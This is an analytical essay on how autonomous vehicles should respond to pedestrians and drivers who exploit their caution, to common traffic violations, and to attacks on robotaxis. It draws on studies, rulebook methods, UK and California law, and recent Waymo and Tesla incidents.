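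This is reassuring about virtual reality as a method, because people in earlier laboratory games had behaved as though a collision were no worse than a delay of about 3 seconds. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because the researchers did not tell participants that the car was automated.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first such test with a physical vehicle. Twenty-seven people each walked across the path of a small one-person vehicle 20 times. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

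The recordings contained 572 moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive at the crossing point together. The pedestrian went first in 57 percent of these, and the vehicle in 43 percent. The experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting position to make the contests close, so these proportions don't show how often people would yield in ordinary use. Between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, people's willingness to yield rose much as the model predicts.

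The best fit again implied that participants considered a collision only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggested that participants trusted the operator to stop the vehicle, or that the figure partly reflects the discomfort of a near miss. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had been testing the operator on purpose.

Neither study compared a car that plays chicken with one that always yields, so we can't tell from them how much the model reduces pushing in. The bridge experiment made this comparison, but only on a screen. A useful next step would be to drive the same small vehicle across a university campus for several months, alternating between the two policies.

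### When unconditional help works better

The argument for penalties so far has assumed that people weigh the consequences of what they do. People also copy each other, so an agent that always behaves well may do some good by example. In *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of AI agent in a simulated population: "Samaritan" agents, which help everybody, including people who never help in return, and "discriminatory" agents, which help only those who cooperate.

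Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, an earlier version of the same work, gives the model in detail. Each simulated person either cooperates or defects, and from time to time compares their payoff with that of somebody else in the population. They copy that individual's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*))

where *d* is how much better the other one is doing, and *β* is how strongly people respond to such differences. Suppose the other individual is ahead by one point. With *β* at 0.1, the person copies them 52 percent of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. With *β* at 5, it is 99 percent.

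Discriminatory agents work by changing the payoffs. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, and these agents make up a share *α* of the population. Cooperators then do better than defectors by *αb* − *c*, so cooperation is the better choice once *α* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is half the population when *b* is twice *c*. Samaritan agents never make cooperation the better choice, because defectors also receive their help and don't lose *c*. But Samaritan agents always cooperate, so others always have cooperators to copy.

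Samaritans do better when people respond weakly to payoffs, because their example then matters more than what they earn. When people respond strongly, few would copy a strategy that earns less, so discriminatory agents do better. Zimmaro and colleagues also found that where people can tell humans from AI agents, cooperation is higher if they ignore how well the AI is doing. This makes sense, since seeing a helper exploited would discourage people from helping.

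The condition that better matches traffic probably depends on the violation. Drivers who roll through stop signs out of habit may be influenced by what the cars around them do, so a robotaxi that always stops could help a little. Drivers who jump queues to save time are more like the control group on the bridge, who watched a considerate car for up to 20 rounds and took advantage of it. The simulated agents also recognise cooperators perfectly, which would be hard for a car that sees somebody for three seconds, and no humans took part in the simulation.

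Later work by some of the same researchers supports firmness. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Among 100 simulated human proposers and 100 receivers, AI agents that rejected unfair offers increased fairness more than agents that always made fair offers. When the simulated people responded very strongly to payoffs, about 58 rejecting agents made both groups fair, while agents that always made fair offers had no effect. Some human evidence points the same way. As mentioned earlier, "fair" AI agents can draw as much cooperation as humans do, but *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that agents with a cooperative persona did not.

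Rejecting an unfair offer is milder than what the car on the bridge did. The receiver gives up a bad deal but doesn't punish the proposer further in the next round. A car does something similar when it refuses to reverse for a driver who has pushed onto a narrow bridge, provided that both have stopped and nobody is in danger.

### Whether deterrence would work on real roads

On the bridge, the offender always met the same car again within a minute. In a city with 1,000 robotaxis, each remembering only the drivers who had pushed in front of it, the next robotaxi an offender met would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one they wronged. If pushing in saves 3 seconds, the punishment at that next meeting would have to delay the driver by more than 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, to outweigh the time saved.

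A company could solve this by sharing the memory across its fleet, but it would then be keeping a record of how members of the public behave. A number plate identifies a vehicle, not its driver, so an offender's spouse or the next person to rent the car could be punished instead. Pedestrians have no plates, so recognising them would require something like face recognition. Even a perfect record would include people whose offence was a mistake.

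Blocking an offender would also delay bystanders. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an offender for 18 seconds on a road where another car arrives every 3 seconds. The five drivers who arrive behind the offender during that time lose about 45 seconds in total, far more than the offender loses. The robotaxi's passenger loses 18 seconds, and so might anybody behind the robotaxi. Some of these people may blame the robotaxi, and an offender who feels provoked may do something more dangerous than pushing in.

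It is also unclear who could authorise a company to do this. Camara and Fox report that the UK Law Commission considered their model in its work on automated vehicles, and that the legal status of imposing even small penalties on the public remains unclear. The legal paper *Autonomous delivery robots* proposes "robot self-defence" and the right to property as a basis for small penalties, and suggests that existing law could treat delivery robots as pedestrians. Self-defence might cover a robot that stays where it is while somebody shoves it, but it seems a poor fit for a car that delays somebody for something they did the day before, because the threat has already passed.

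The police and courts exist partly so that people don't have to retaliate themselves. They can also hear an explanation, such as that the driver was rushing somebody to hospital. A company that retaliated through its cars would be the victim, judge and enforcer, and it would profit from faster trips if people became afraid to get in its cars' way.

### Horns, video evidence and street design

Honking is the mildest available response. It works immediately, doesn't require the car to remember past encounters, and alerts drivers who made an honest mistake. If a car yields but always honks at people who push in, the embarrassment only has to outweigh the few seconds they saved to discourage them. But some people won't care, and everybody nearby hears the horn, including residents trying to sleep. A brief honk makes sense when somebody creates a danger, but a car that honked through a whole encounter,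 as the one on the bridge did, would quickly become a nuisance.

Video evidence suits rarer and more serious conduct. Robotaxis already carry cameras, so companies could pass recordings of dangerous driving to the police. In the bridge experiment, two seconds were worth a cent, so saving three seconds was worth 1.5 cents. A 100-dollar fine would offset that gain even if drivers received it for only about one offence in 6,700, but they may ignore odds that small or never hear about the fines. Much pushing in is rude but not clearly illegal, and a fleet that reported every minor offence would amount to a surveillance network that nobody voted for. Companies should probably report only what a human victim would reasonably report, and publish their criteria.

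Changing the street avoids the need to identify anybody. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) suggests that cities may need new traffic regulations if people can dominate cautious cars. Warwick Business School's *Autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads* raises the more drastic possibility of separating the traffic altogether. Separation would remove most conflicts, but it would be expensive, and pedestrians could lose access to streets they now share.

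Smaller changes may be enough where the trouble is concentrated in a few places. A traffic light at each end of a one-lane bridge would replace arguments about who arrived first with a rule everybody can see. Anyone who still pushed in would be running a red light, which police already know how to handle. The light would make some drivers wait at an empty bridge, but it would treat robotaxis and human drivers alike, and a public authority would have decided to install it.

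## Deciding whether to break the rules that people break

Most drivers stop at red lights, but many habitually speed a little, roll through stop signs or cross solid lines to get past delivery vans. A self-driving car that never breaks these rules will sometimes be the only car on the road obeying them, so its designers have to decide which common violations, if any, it should copy.

A single answer is unlikely to suit every rule that people break. Crossing a painted line to pass a stopped truck can be the safest way out of a blocked lane, whereas speeding mostly saves time and makes any crash worse.

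### Why engineers have wanted to copy human drivers

In 2014 Dolgov told Reuters that Google's self-driving cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the surrounding traffic did, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. A car that moves at a different speed from everybody else makes other drivers brake, change lanes or follow too closely. Norman's view that the right amount of aggression depends on the local culture also supports matching the surrounding traffic.

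Drivers also predict what other drivers will do more from experience than from the law. If nearly everybody rolls through a stop sign, the driver behind an automated car may expect it to roll through too, and run into it when it stops. Waymo gave predictability as one reason for making its cars more assertive, although it says they still stop fully at stop signs.

Written rules can also conflict. A driver behind a broken-down truck may have a duty to stay on their side of the line and a duty not to obstruct traffic. People resolve this with common sense, and police seldom object.

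Perhaps the best argument for mirroring human rule-breaking is that the real rules are partly the ones police enforce. British police guidance, for example, generally starts penalties at 10 percent plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway. Lawmakers know this and leave the limit alone, so a self-driving car that never exceeds 70 is arguably stricter than society wants. But the tolerance exists partly because speedometers are imprecise and people's attention wanders, and a car programmed to drive at 79 leaves no margin for error.

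### What changes when a whole fleet does it

Others in the field favored obeying the law. Raj Rajkumar, who co-led a self-driving laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2015 that his group debated the question constantly and had decided to stick to the speed limit, although almost everybody on the highway overtook its car. Jonathan Adkins, who led an association of US state highway safety offices, called it egregious that Tesla had decided to program cars to roll through stop signs.

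A person who speeds decides for one car on one day and may lose their licence, but a company decides for its whole fleet. Parking tickets in San Francisco give some idea of how minor violations add up at that scale. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo's cars received 4,178 parking tickets there in 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 to about 145, though the fleet also grew. Almost a quarter of the tickets were for using spaces reserved for vehicles such as tour buses. A single stretch of kerb near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets, whereas a human driver would probably have learned to avoid it after two or three.

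These fines totalled $957,008, or about $115 each, and Waymo pays them through a city programme for fleets. The company says it is working to improve its parking. A tour bus that can't reach its stop is affected in the same way whether or not Waymo decided to copy delivery drivers, and nothing suggests that it did.

Rare dangers also add up faster across a fleet. Suppose that rolling through a stop sign injures someone once in 10 million times. A driver who rolls through ten a day could expect to injure someone about once in 2,700 years. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to Maxwell, and plans to have 20,000 within 14 months. If each car rolled through 100 stop signs a day, the current fleet could expect to injure someone every 25 days, and the larger fleet every five. The company can therefore foresee that somebody will get hurt, even though no individual stop is more dangerous, and this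 makes it harder to justify taking the risk to save a second.

Robotaxis might also weaken norms that are already fragile. In the simulations by Zimmaro and colleagues, people copied those who were doing well, so a robotaxi that got ahead by rolling through a stop sign could lead more drivers to do the same. This is speculative and deserves little weight until someone measures whether drivers stop more or less fully where robotaxis are common.

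The harm to pedestrians is easier to see. "Smooth flow" usually means smooth for cars, and many of the violations that drivers forgive in each other are bad for pedestrians. For instance, drivers often fail to stop for people at crosswalks. A self-driving car that copied the drivers around it would do the same, and pedestrians would still have to wait when they have the right of way.

### A truck stopped beside a double line

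Suppose an agent is driving on a two-lane street with a solid double line, and an unattended delivery truck is blocking its lane. The agent can't get past without crossing the line. If it waits, it holds up everyone behind it, and some of those drivers may try to overtake both vehicles at once, which would keep them on the wrong side of the road for longer than passing the truck alone.

The agent needs a long enough view to pass safely. If it pulls out 10 metres behind a 10-metre truck and returns to its lane 10 metres beyond it, it travels 30 metres, which takes 6 seconds at 5 m/s. A car approaching at 30 mph covers 80 metres in that time, so it must be at least 110 metres away when the agent sets off. If the designers allow for a car approaching at 40 mph, the distance rises to about 137 metres. On a bend with 100 metres of visibility, the agent should stay behind the truck or ask a remote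 operator for help.

The agent must also be fairly sure that the truck is parked. If the truck is only waiting in a queue at a traffic light, the agent will pull out, find no space ahead of it and end up facing oncoming traffic.

Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle is the strongest of the three cases for doing what people do, because waiting holds up other people and a careful pass puts hardly anyone at risk. In Britain it can be legal, since the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. Where the law has no such exception, legislators could add one, which seems better than leaving each company to invent its own.

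### Ranking the rules

Until they do, the software needs some way to handle the conflict. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and Sarah Thornton compared two ways to program a traffic rule. If the rule is a constraint, the car never crosses the double line and stays behind the truck. The rule can also be a cost, which is a penalty that the software weighs against benefits such as saving time, so the car crosses when the benefit is large enough. But if the software treats everything as a cost and gives any weight to time, a long enough delay could outweigh the danger of passing too close to a pedestrian.

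Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranked rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed the method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives an outcome zero if it complies and a higher score the worse the violation. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more severely than *y*, *y* breaks a higher-ranked rule more severely than *x*.

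The following table applies a small, made-up rulebook to the truck. It assumes that the truck will stay for five minutes and that the oncoming lane is clear.

| Rule, most important first | Wait | Squeeze past within the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't collide with anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay 1 metre away from the truck | 0 | 0.8 metres too close | 0 |
| Keep out of the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 6 seconds |
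| Don't hold up traffic | 300 seconds | 0 | 0 |

With this ranking, the agent waits, because waiting breaks only the least important rule. It would wait even a day, since no amount of delay can outweigh a higher rule. If the last two rules were swapped, the agent would cross the line to avoid even one second of delay.

The designer can fix this by changing what a rule measures. If the delay rule outranks the line rule but counts only the time after the first 30 seconds, the agent can wait half a minute in case the driver comes back, and then cross the line. The agent rejects squeezing past the truck under either order, because somebody might step out or open a door.

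A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If two unranked rules favour different outcomes, the method leaves the choice open, and engineers can add a ranking later to suit a particular city. This is useful when laws and customs vary. A regulator can also read the priorities in the rulebook instead of inferring them from thousands of weights.

The ranking is harder to apply when the agent doesn't know what will happen. Every option in the table has a collision score of zero, but the agent can only estimate the chance of a collision, which is never exactly zero. If the top rule were to minimise that chance, even the tiniest reduction would take priority over all the lower rules, and the car would freeze like the robots in the cafeteria. So designers need a threshold of acceptable risk here too, and they can't derive it from the rulebook.

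### Rolling through an empty stop sign

Tesla began letting some of its cars roll through stop signs in October 2020, with an early version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report to NHTSA, a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was sufficient and the car had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

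After two meetings with the regulator that month, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in nearly 54,000 cars with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issue, because the car continued only if its view was clear.

This argument is partly right, because a human driver needs time to look in each direction, while cameras on every side of a car cover all directions continuously. But the feature depended on what the car had detected, which could be wrong. Koopman objected at the time that all-way stops often protect places where children cross, and that the software could miss a child. Stopping gives the system another second or two to correct a detection error, and it shows anyone about to cross that the car isn't moving.

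The benefit is also tiny. If a car accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², rolling through at 5.6 mph instead of stopping saves 1.25 seconds, plus however long the car would have stood still.

The usual arguments for copying human drivers also don't apply at an empty junction, because there is no traffic to keep flowing and nobody to surprise, except perhaps a driver close behind. At a busy junction the agent may need to assert its turn, but it can stop first and then creep forward. The recall therefore seems right, even without a known crash.

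### Driving at 65 when everyone else is doing 75

Speeding is a harder case because obeying the law affects people nearby. Suppose the limit is 65 mph, traffic is moving at 75 and there are 20 vehicles per mile in each lane. An agent that keeps to the limit is 10 mph slower than everyone else, so 10 × 20 = 200 vehicles an hour pass it in each adjacent lane, or one every 18 seconds. Drivers behind it in its own lane have to change lanes to get past, and each lane change is a chance for someone to make a mistake.

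An agent that speeds at 75 mph instead of driving at 65 saves its passenger 74 seconds on a 10-mile trip, but it also needs a third more distance to brake, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and (75/65)² is 1.33. With braking of 8 m/s², it stops in 70 metres instead of 53. At the point where the slower car would have stopped, the faster one would still be travelling at about 37 mph.

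The evidence that slower cars cause crashes is weaker than it looks. David Solomon, a US government researcher, found in 1964 that drivers on rural highways were least likely to crash at around the average speed, with the risk rising for slower and faster drivers. Engineers have since cited the finding as a reason to keep up with traffic. But some of the slow cars in such crash data were slow because they were turning or joining the road, which is risky for other reasons. Later Australian studies by Craig Kloeden and colleagues compared crashed cars with others travelling freely on the same roads. They found a steep rise in risk above the average speed but no comparable rise below it.

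A large fleet might also slow traffic down. If one car in ten drove at 65 instead of 75, the average speed would fall from 75 to 74. A common rule of thumb in road safety is that deaths vary with the fourth power of the average speed, so this drop would mean about 5 percent fewer deaths. But the rule comes from changes that affected traffic as a whole, and it may not hold when a few slow cars increase the spread of speeds.

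The agent can avoid most of the trouble by keeping to the right-hand lane. California limits heavy trucks to 55 mph, so drivers there already expect slow vehicles in that lane, and only one lane of faster traffic runs beside the agent. The agent may occasionally have to speed up briefly to merge or get out of somebody's way, but copying the 75 mph traffic as a general policy looks hard to justify.

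Tesla lets its customers make this choice. In October 2025 it released a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next most aggressive profile, "Hurry". NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla about the profile, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Holding the driver responsible may be enough for a supervised car, although it is hard to reconcile with offering speeding as a setting. It can't work for a robotaxi, which has no driver.

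### Breaking a rule only to avoid danger

A narrower policy would let the agent break a rule only if obeying it would be dangerous. California has long applied such a policy to the people who supervise automated cars in testing. The 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations requires them to obey traffic law whether or not the car is driving itself, "except when necessary for the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users.

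Gerdes and colleagues worked out a version for the cars themselves in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They start from the duty of care that road users owe each other. In ordinary traffic, a car fulfils this duty by following the rules. If another road user fails in their duty, for example by drifting across the centre line, the car may break a rule to avoid a crash, but not by hitting a third person who would otherwise have been safe. For example, it could swerve over a double line into an empty lane, but it could not do so if it would hit a cyclist there.

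This resembles the last rule of RSS and handles emergencies well. It is also hard to abuse, because a company can't plan to have an emergency on every trip.

But it doesn't permit the most reasonable of the three violations, going around the stopped truck. The truck causes delay but usually no danger, so a car that followed this policy strictly would stay behind it. The policy would also forbid rolling through the empty stop sign, which seems right. People would disagree about speeding, because Dolgov argued that keeping to the limit could be dangerous. If a company may rely on a general belief that slower cars are less safe, the exception covers most speeding on American freeways. The company should have to identify a specific danger, such as a truck closing in from behind on a merging lane.

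Perhaps agents should break rules freely in emergencies, as Gerdes and colleagues propose, and otherwise only where a public authority has written an exception. They would then need a rulebook mainly to put those exceptions in order, and their designers wouldn't have to decide which laws matter.

### What a system learns from human driving

Many newer systems learn to drive from recordings of people, and they can pick up violations that their designers never chose to copy.

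Suppose 80 percent of the recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 3 mph and the other 20 percent stop. The training method affects what a system learns from these recordings.

- If the system imitates the range of human behaviour, it will roll through on about 80 percent of its visits.
- If it always picks the most common action, it will roll through every time. A habit of most drivers becomes a habit of every car.
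- If it minimises the squared error of its speed, it will aim for the average, 2.4 mph, and never stop, although a fifth of the people did.

Deleting the illegal recordings would remove four fifths of the data for that junction, including what drivers did when a pedestrian appeared. Engineers can instead give lawful examples more weight, penalise violations during training or have a separate program check each plan against the rules. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (2018) found that imitation alone was not enough, even with 30 million examples, and added penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The same approach could penalise a rolling stop, although a learned driver may still make one because penalties discourage violations without ruling them out.

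Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) says that Tesla staff graded videos of human driving, and that Musk told them to look for what a "five-star Uber driver" would do. In a demonstration, a car trained this way steered around bins and fallen cones, crossing lane lines and breaking some rules where necessary. That is impressive and probably what most passengers would want. But passengers also like to arrive quickly, and pedestrians don't rate Uber drivers, so this standard could favor passengers' speed over pedestrians' safety.

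In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. It mainly concerns cars that ran red lights and cars that entered oncoming lanes or turned the wrong way. By December 2025 the agency knew of at least 80 violations, and in early 2026 it gave Tesla more time to answer its questions. A separate NHTSA inquiry, upgraded in March 2026, concerns how the system performs in poor visibility.

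The violations in these reports seem more likely to come from misreading signals and lanes than from copying people, because most drivers don't run red lights or turn into oncoming traffic. Investigators could test this by checking whether the violations cluster where human drivers commit the same ones.

### What British law allows

In November 2018, before any robotaxis arrived in Britain, two bodies that advise on law reform published a consultation paper on automated cars. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether these cars should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police accept, mount the pavement, or edge through a group of pedestrians. The replies were divided.

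Sometimes a car can avoid a crash only by mounting the pavement, and the principles of Gerdes and colleagues would allow this if nobody is on the pavement. It is less clear whether a car should do so to let an ambulance through. The Highway Code tells drivers to avoid mounting the kerb when they make way for an emergency vehicle, presumably because people on the pavement may not be watching for cars.

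The question about edging forward described a car that gave a pedestrian who did not move "some chance of being injured". The Commissions were addressing a real problem, since a car that never edges forward could be stuck outside a football stadium until the crowd goes home. But the test for a bluff applies here too. A car can put some pressure on people by creeping towards them at walking pace, as long as it doesn't rely on them to jump aside. If they stay where they are, it should stop and wait.

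Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" to gain authorisation. The act defines "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, and it does not list any permitted violations. The company behind the car answers to the regulator for infractions, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune while the car drives itself. The government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

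An "acceptably low" risk leaves room for mistakes and emergencies, but much less room for a deliberate policy of breaking the rules. A car programmed to do 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway would commit an infraction on almost every long trip, and it is hard to see how a regulator could call that a low risk. Passing the truck is not a problem, because the Highway Code already allows it.

### Notices without fines in California

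Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how alleged violations by autonomous vehicles are reported. An officer who sees one can leave a notice of noncompliance in the car or send it to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer reasonably believed that the car was putting people at risk, they can request a priority review, which shortens the company's deadline to 24 hours. A company that fails to report a notice can lose its permit.

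*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, as saying that the manufacturer "is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This is sensible, because punishing a single car would achieve nothing if the others ran the same software.

According to Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*, the notices carry no fines or licence points, and critics say the rules don't go far enough. But a fine of the usual size would do little to deter a company that has already paid nearly a million dollars for parking. The DMV's power to restrict, suspend or revoke a permit after investigating a notice is a much bigger threat.

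The law makes no exception for violations that everybody commits. An officer can still overlook a robotaxi doing 68 in a 65 zone, just as they would a human driver. But notices about robotaxis accumulate at the DMV. A hundred of them for the same rolling stop, from police in different cities, would be evidence of a design decision rather than just a common habit, as it would be with a hundred tickets to human drivers.

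### The police traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while the California Highway Patrol cleared debris from the road. Nobody was hurt. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* gives the fullest account. It says the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, an officer swerved to close the gap, and the Waymo moved back into its lane with the other traffic. Maxwell's description of the video is more alarming. It says the car sped past other traffic and came dangerously close to a patrol car.

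Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, suggested that the car had not recognised what the police were doing, and wondered whether it needed to see flashing lights. If so, the car made a perception error, which no policy on mirroring would have directly caused or prevented. But the other drivers had all stayed behind the patrol cars, and an agent that asked why nobody was using an apparently open lane might have done the same. An agent can learn from what people around it do without copying their violations.

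The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Under the rules that took effect in July, companies must run an emergency line that connects first responders to a remote operator within 30 seconds. That could help at a fire or crash scene, but an officer weaving across a freeway to slow traffic can't be expected to make a phone call.

The three Waymos had entered the construction closure on Highway 101 a day earlier, near Burlingame. As Groveman explained in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, these incursions were the main reason for the DMV's order of 11 November, and the traffic break contributed. The order covers both paid service and driverless testing on the state's freeways.

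Waymo had already tried to fix the construction problem. It stopped using freeways in May 2026 and then recalled 3,871 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars began returning to freeways in late July with new software. In Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a company spokesperson called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with three cars entering the same closure after an update meant to prevent it.

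Waymo's nationwide pause also covers Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply. The company still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it gets its permission back, and the DMV has given no timetable. The pause was still in place on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*.

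## Responding to obstruction, harassment and attack

People who jump queues or run red lights want to get somewhere, and they leave the agent alone once they are past it. But someone who stands in front of a robotaxi to frighten its passenger wants to keep the car there, so giving way doesn't end the encounter and the agent needs another way to escape.

### What people have done to driverless cars

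People began attacking Waymo's self-driving vans soon after the company started testing them in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* mentions nearly two dozen attacks there over two years. In one, a man walked up to a van at a junction and slashed its tyre.

In July 2023 members of a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which then stopped until somebody took the cone away. The group opposed the expansion of robotaxi services and told people to choose empty cars, but Waymo called the tactic vandalism.

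Crowds have done more damage. During Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, people broke the windows of an empty Waymo and set off fireworks inside it, and the car burned (Mollman, 2024). *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) describes damage to several more in Los Angeles. In a milder case, police in Denver suspect one man of egging Waymos about 30 times since September 2026, but they aren't sure they can charge him with a crime (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*).

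Drivers can attack too. In one crash that Understanding AI found in Waymo's reports to NHTSA, an SUV cut off a Waymo, which stopped. The SUV then reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. The driver's motive isn't in the report, but the second collision suggests that this was probably deliberate.

The worst cases for passengers have come in 2026. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how a man stopped a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people in San Francisco that January. For about six minutes, he punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot.

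On 9 May, two men attacked a Waymo in the city's Marina District while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* says that the car stayed put after one man grabbed its bumper, and that remote staff declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed the windows and climbed on top. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) says the attack lasted about 10 minutes.

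Waymo has repeatedly said such events are rare, which is probably true, but it has not published a count. The company provided 15 million trips in 2025. If somebody threatened the passengers on one in 100,000 of them, that would be 150 trips a year, or about three a week.

### Why a safety rule helps the attacker

All of these attackers could rely on the car not to drive into them, because a robotaxi is almost certain to wait, whereas a taxi driver might panic and accelerate.

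If cars were allowed to push into attackers, they would often push into the wrong people. Suppose people obstruct a fleet's cars 10,000 times a year and 100 of those encounters are attacks. If the software recognises 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other encounters, it will raise 293 alarms, of which 198 will be false, so about two thirds of the people the cars pushed into would be harmless.

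So the limit on driving towards people should stay, but a car can follow it and still move. In Fulop's case, Waymo's support staff said they would not direct the car away if somebody was standing nearby. That restriction is much broader than never moving towards a person, and it lets anybody who stays close to the car keep it from leaving.

### Staying still with the doors locked

Staying still is the standard response. Waymo told riders on a 2024 help page that the car might not move until police arrived. Staying still protects the attacker and bystanders almost perfectly, but the passenger has to rely on the car's windows for protection.

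So far, closed windows have mostly been enough to protect robotaxi passengers. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man who pulled a knife outside a stopped car in late 2024, waved it and walked away. Gazetteer SF could find no case of a violent assault or robbery of a robotaxi passenger. In Los Angeles in 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and banged on the windows, demanding that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told the New York Times that he had felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

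This is an advantage over a taxi, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of cases in which the attackers lost interest. In August 2025 a man allegedly caved in a Waymo's windshield with both feet while a passenger was inside, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Fulop thought his attacker would have got through if he had kept hitting the same window. Locked doors work well against people who want to shout or bang on the car, but much less well against somebody determined to get in.

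### Reversing or turning away

Driving away gets the passenger out of danger without punishing anybody, unlike the penalties considered for queue-jumpers. The main risk is to people the car can't detect and to anybody leaning on it or holding on to it. Reversing also moves the car towards anybody behind it.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains its California passenger safety plan, says that its cars can leave emergency scenes by making a multi-point turn, but doesn't say that they will do this when somebody attacks. The plan also says that specially trained staff can move a car remotely, at very low speed and over a very short distance, in "very limited circumstances", such as getting it out of a freeway lane. So whether Waymo moves a car remotely during an attack is partly a matter of policy.

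The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that got stranded at a level crossing in November 2026 and reversed through the lowered gate to clear the tracks. Damaging the gate was clearly better than waiting for a train. The decision would be much harder if a person were in the way.

A car may be unable to drive away safely if somebody covers its sensors. In February 2024 somebody tried to do this to a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his husband. Scott Moura, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared it to blindfolding a driver (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). Waymo's plan is for a car to stop, or remain stopped, when it detects tampering with its external sensors. That is right if the car can't see where it would be going. But if somebody has covered only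 a front sensor, the rear ones may still show that the road behind is empty.

### Warnings, remote staff and the police

A Waymo can honk and play messages through external speakers, including "Stop. Authorities are on their way." This is easy to do and may be enough to stop a drunk person, but it could also provoke an angry one or draw a crowd. A crowd doesn't always help. Bystanders cheered on Fulop's attacker, although their cheering distracted him, and the car drove off when he moved away from it.

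The safety plan, dated January 2026, also says that the car may prompt riders to use a screen to honk the horn or signal that they urgently need help. Yet Watson said he couldn't honk during the attack in May. The prompt may not have appeared, or he may not have found it while somebody was breaking the windshield in front of him. A button that is always available in the same place would be safer than one that depends on the software recognising an attack.

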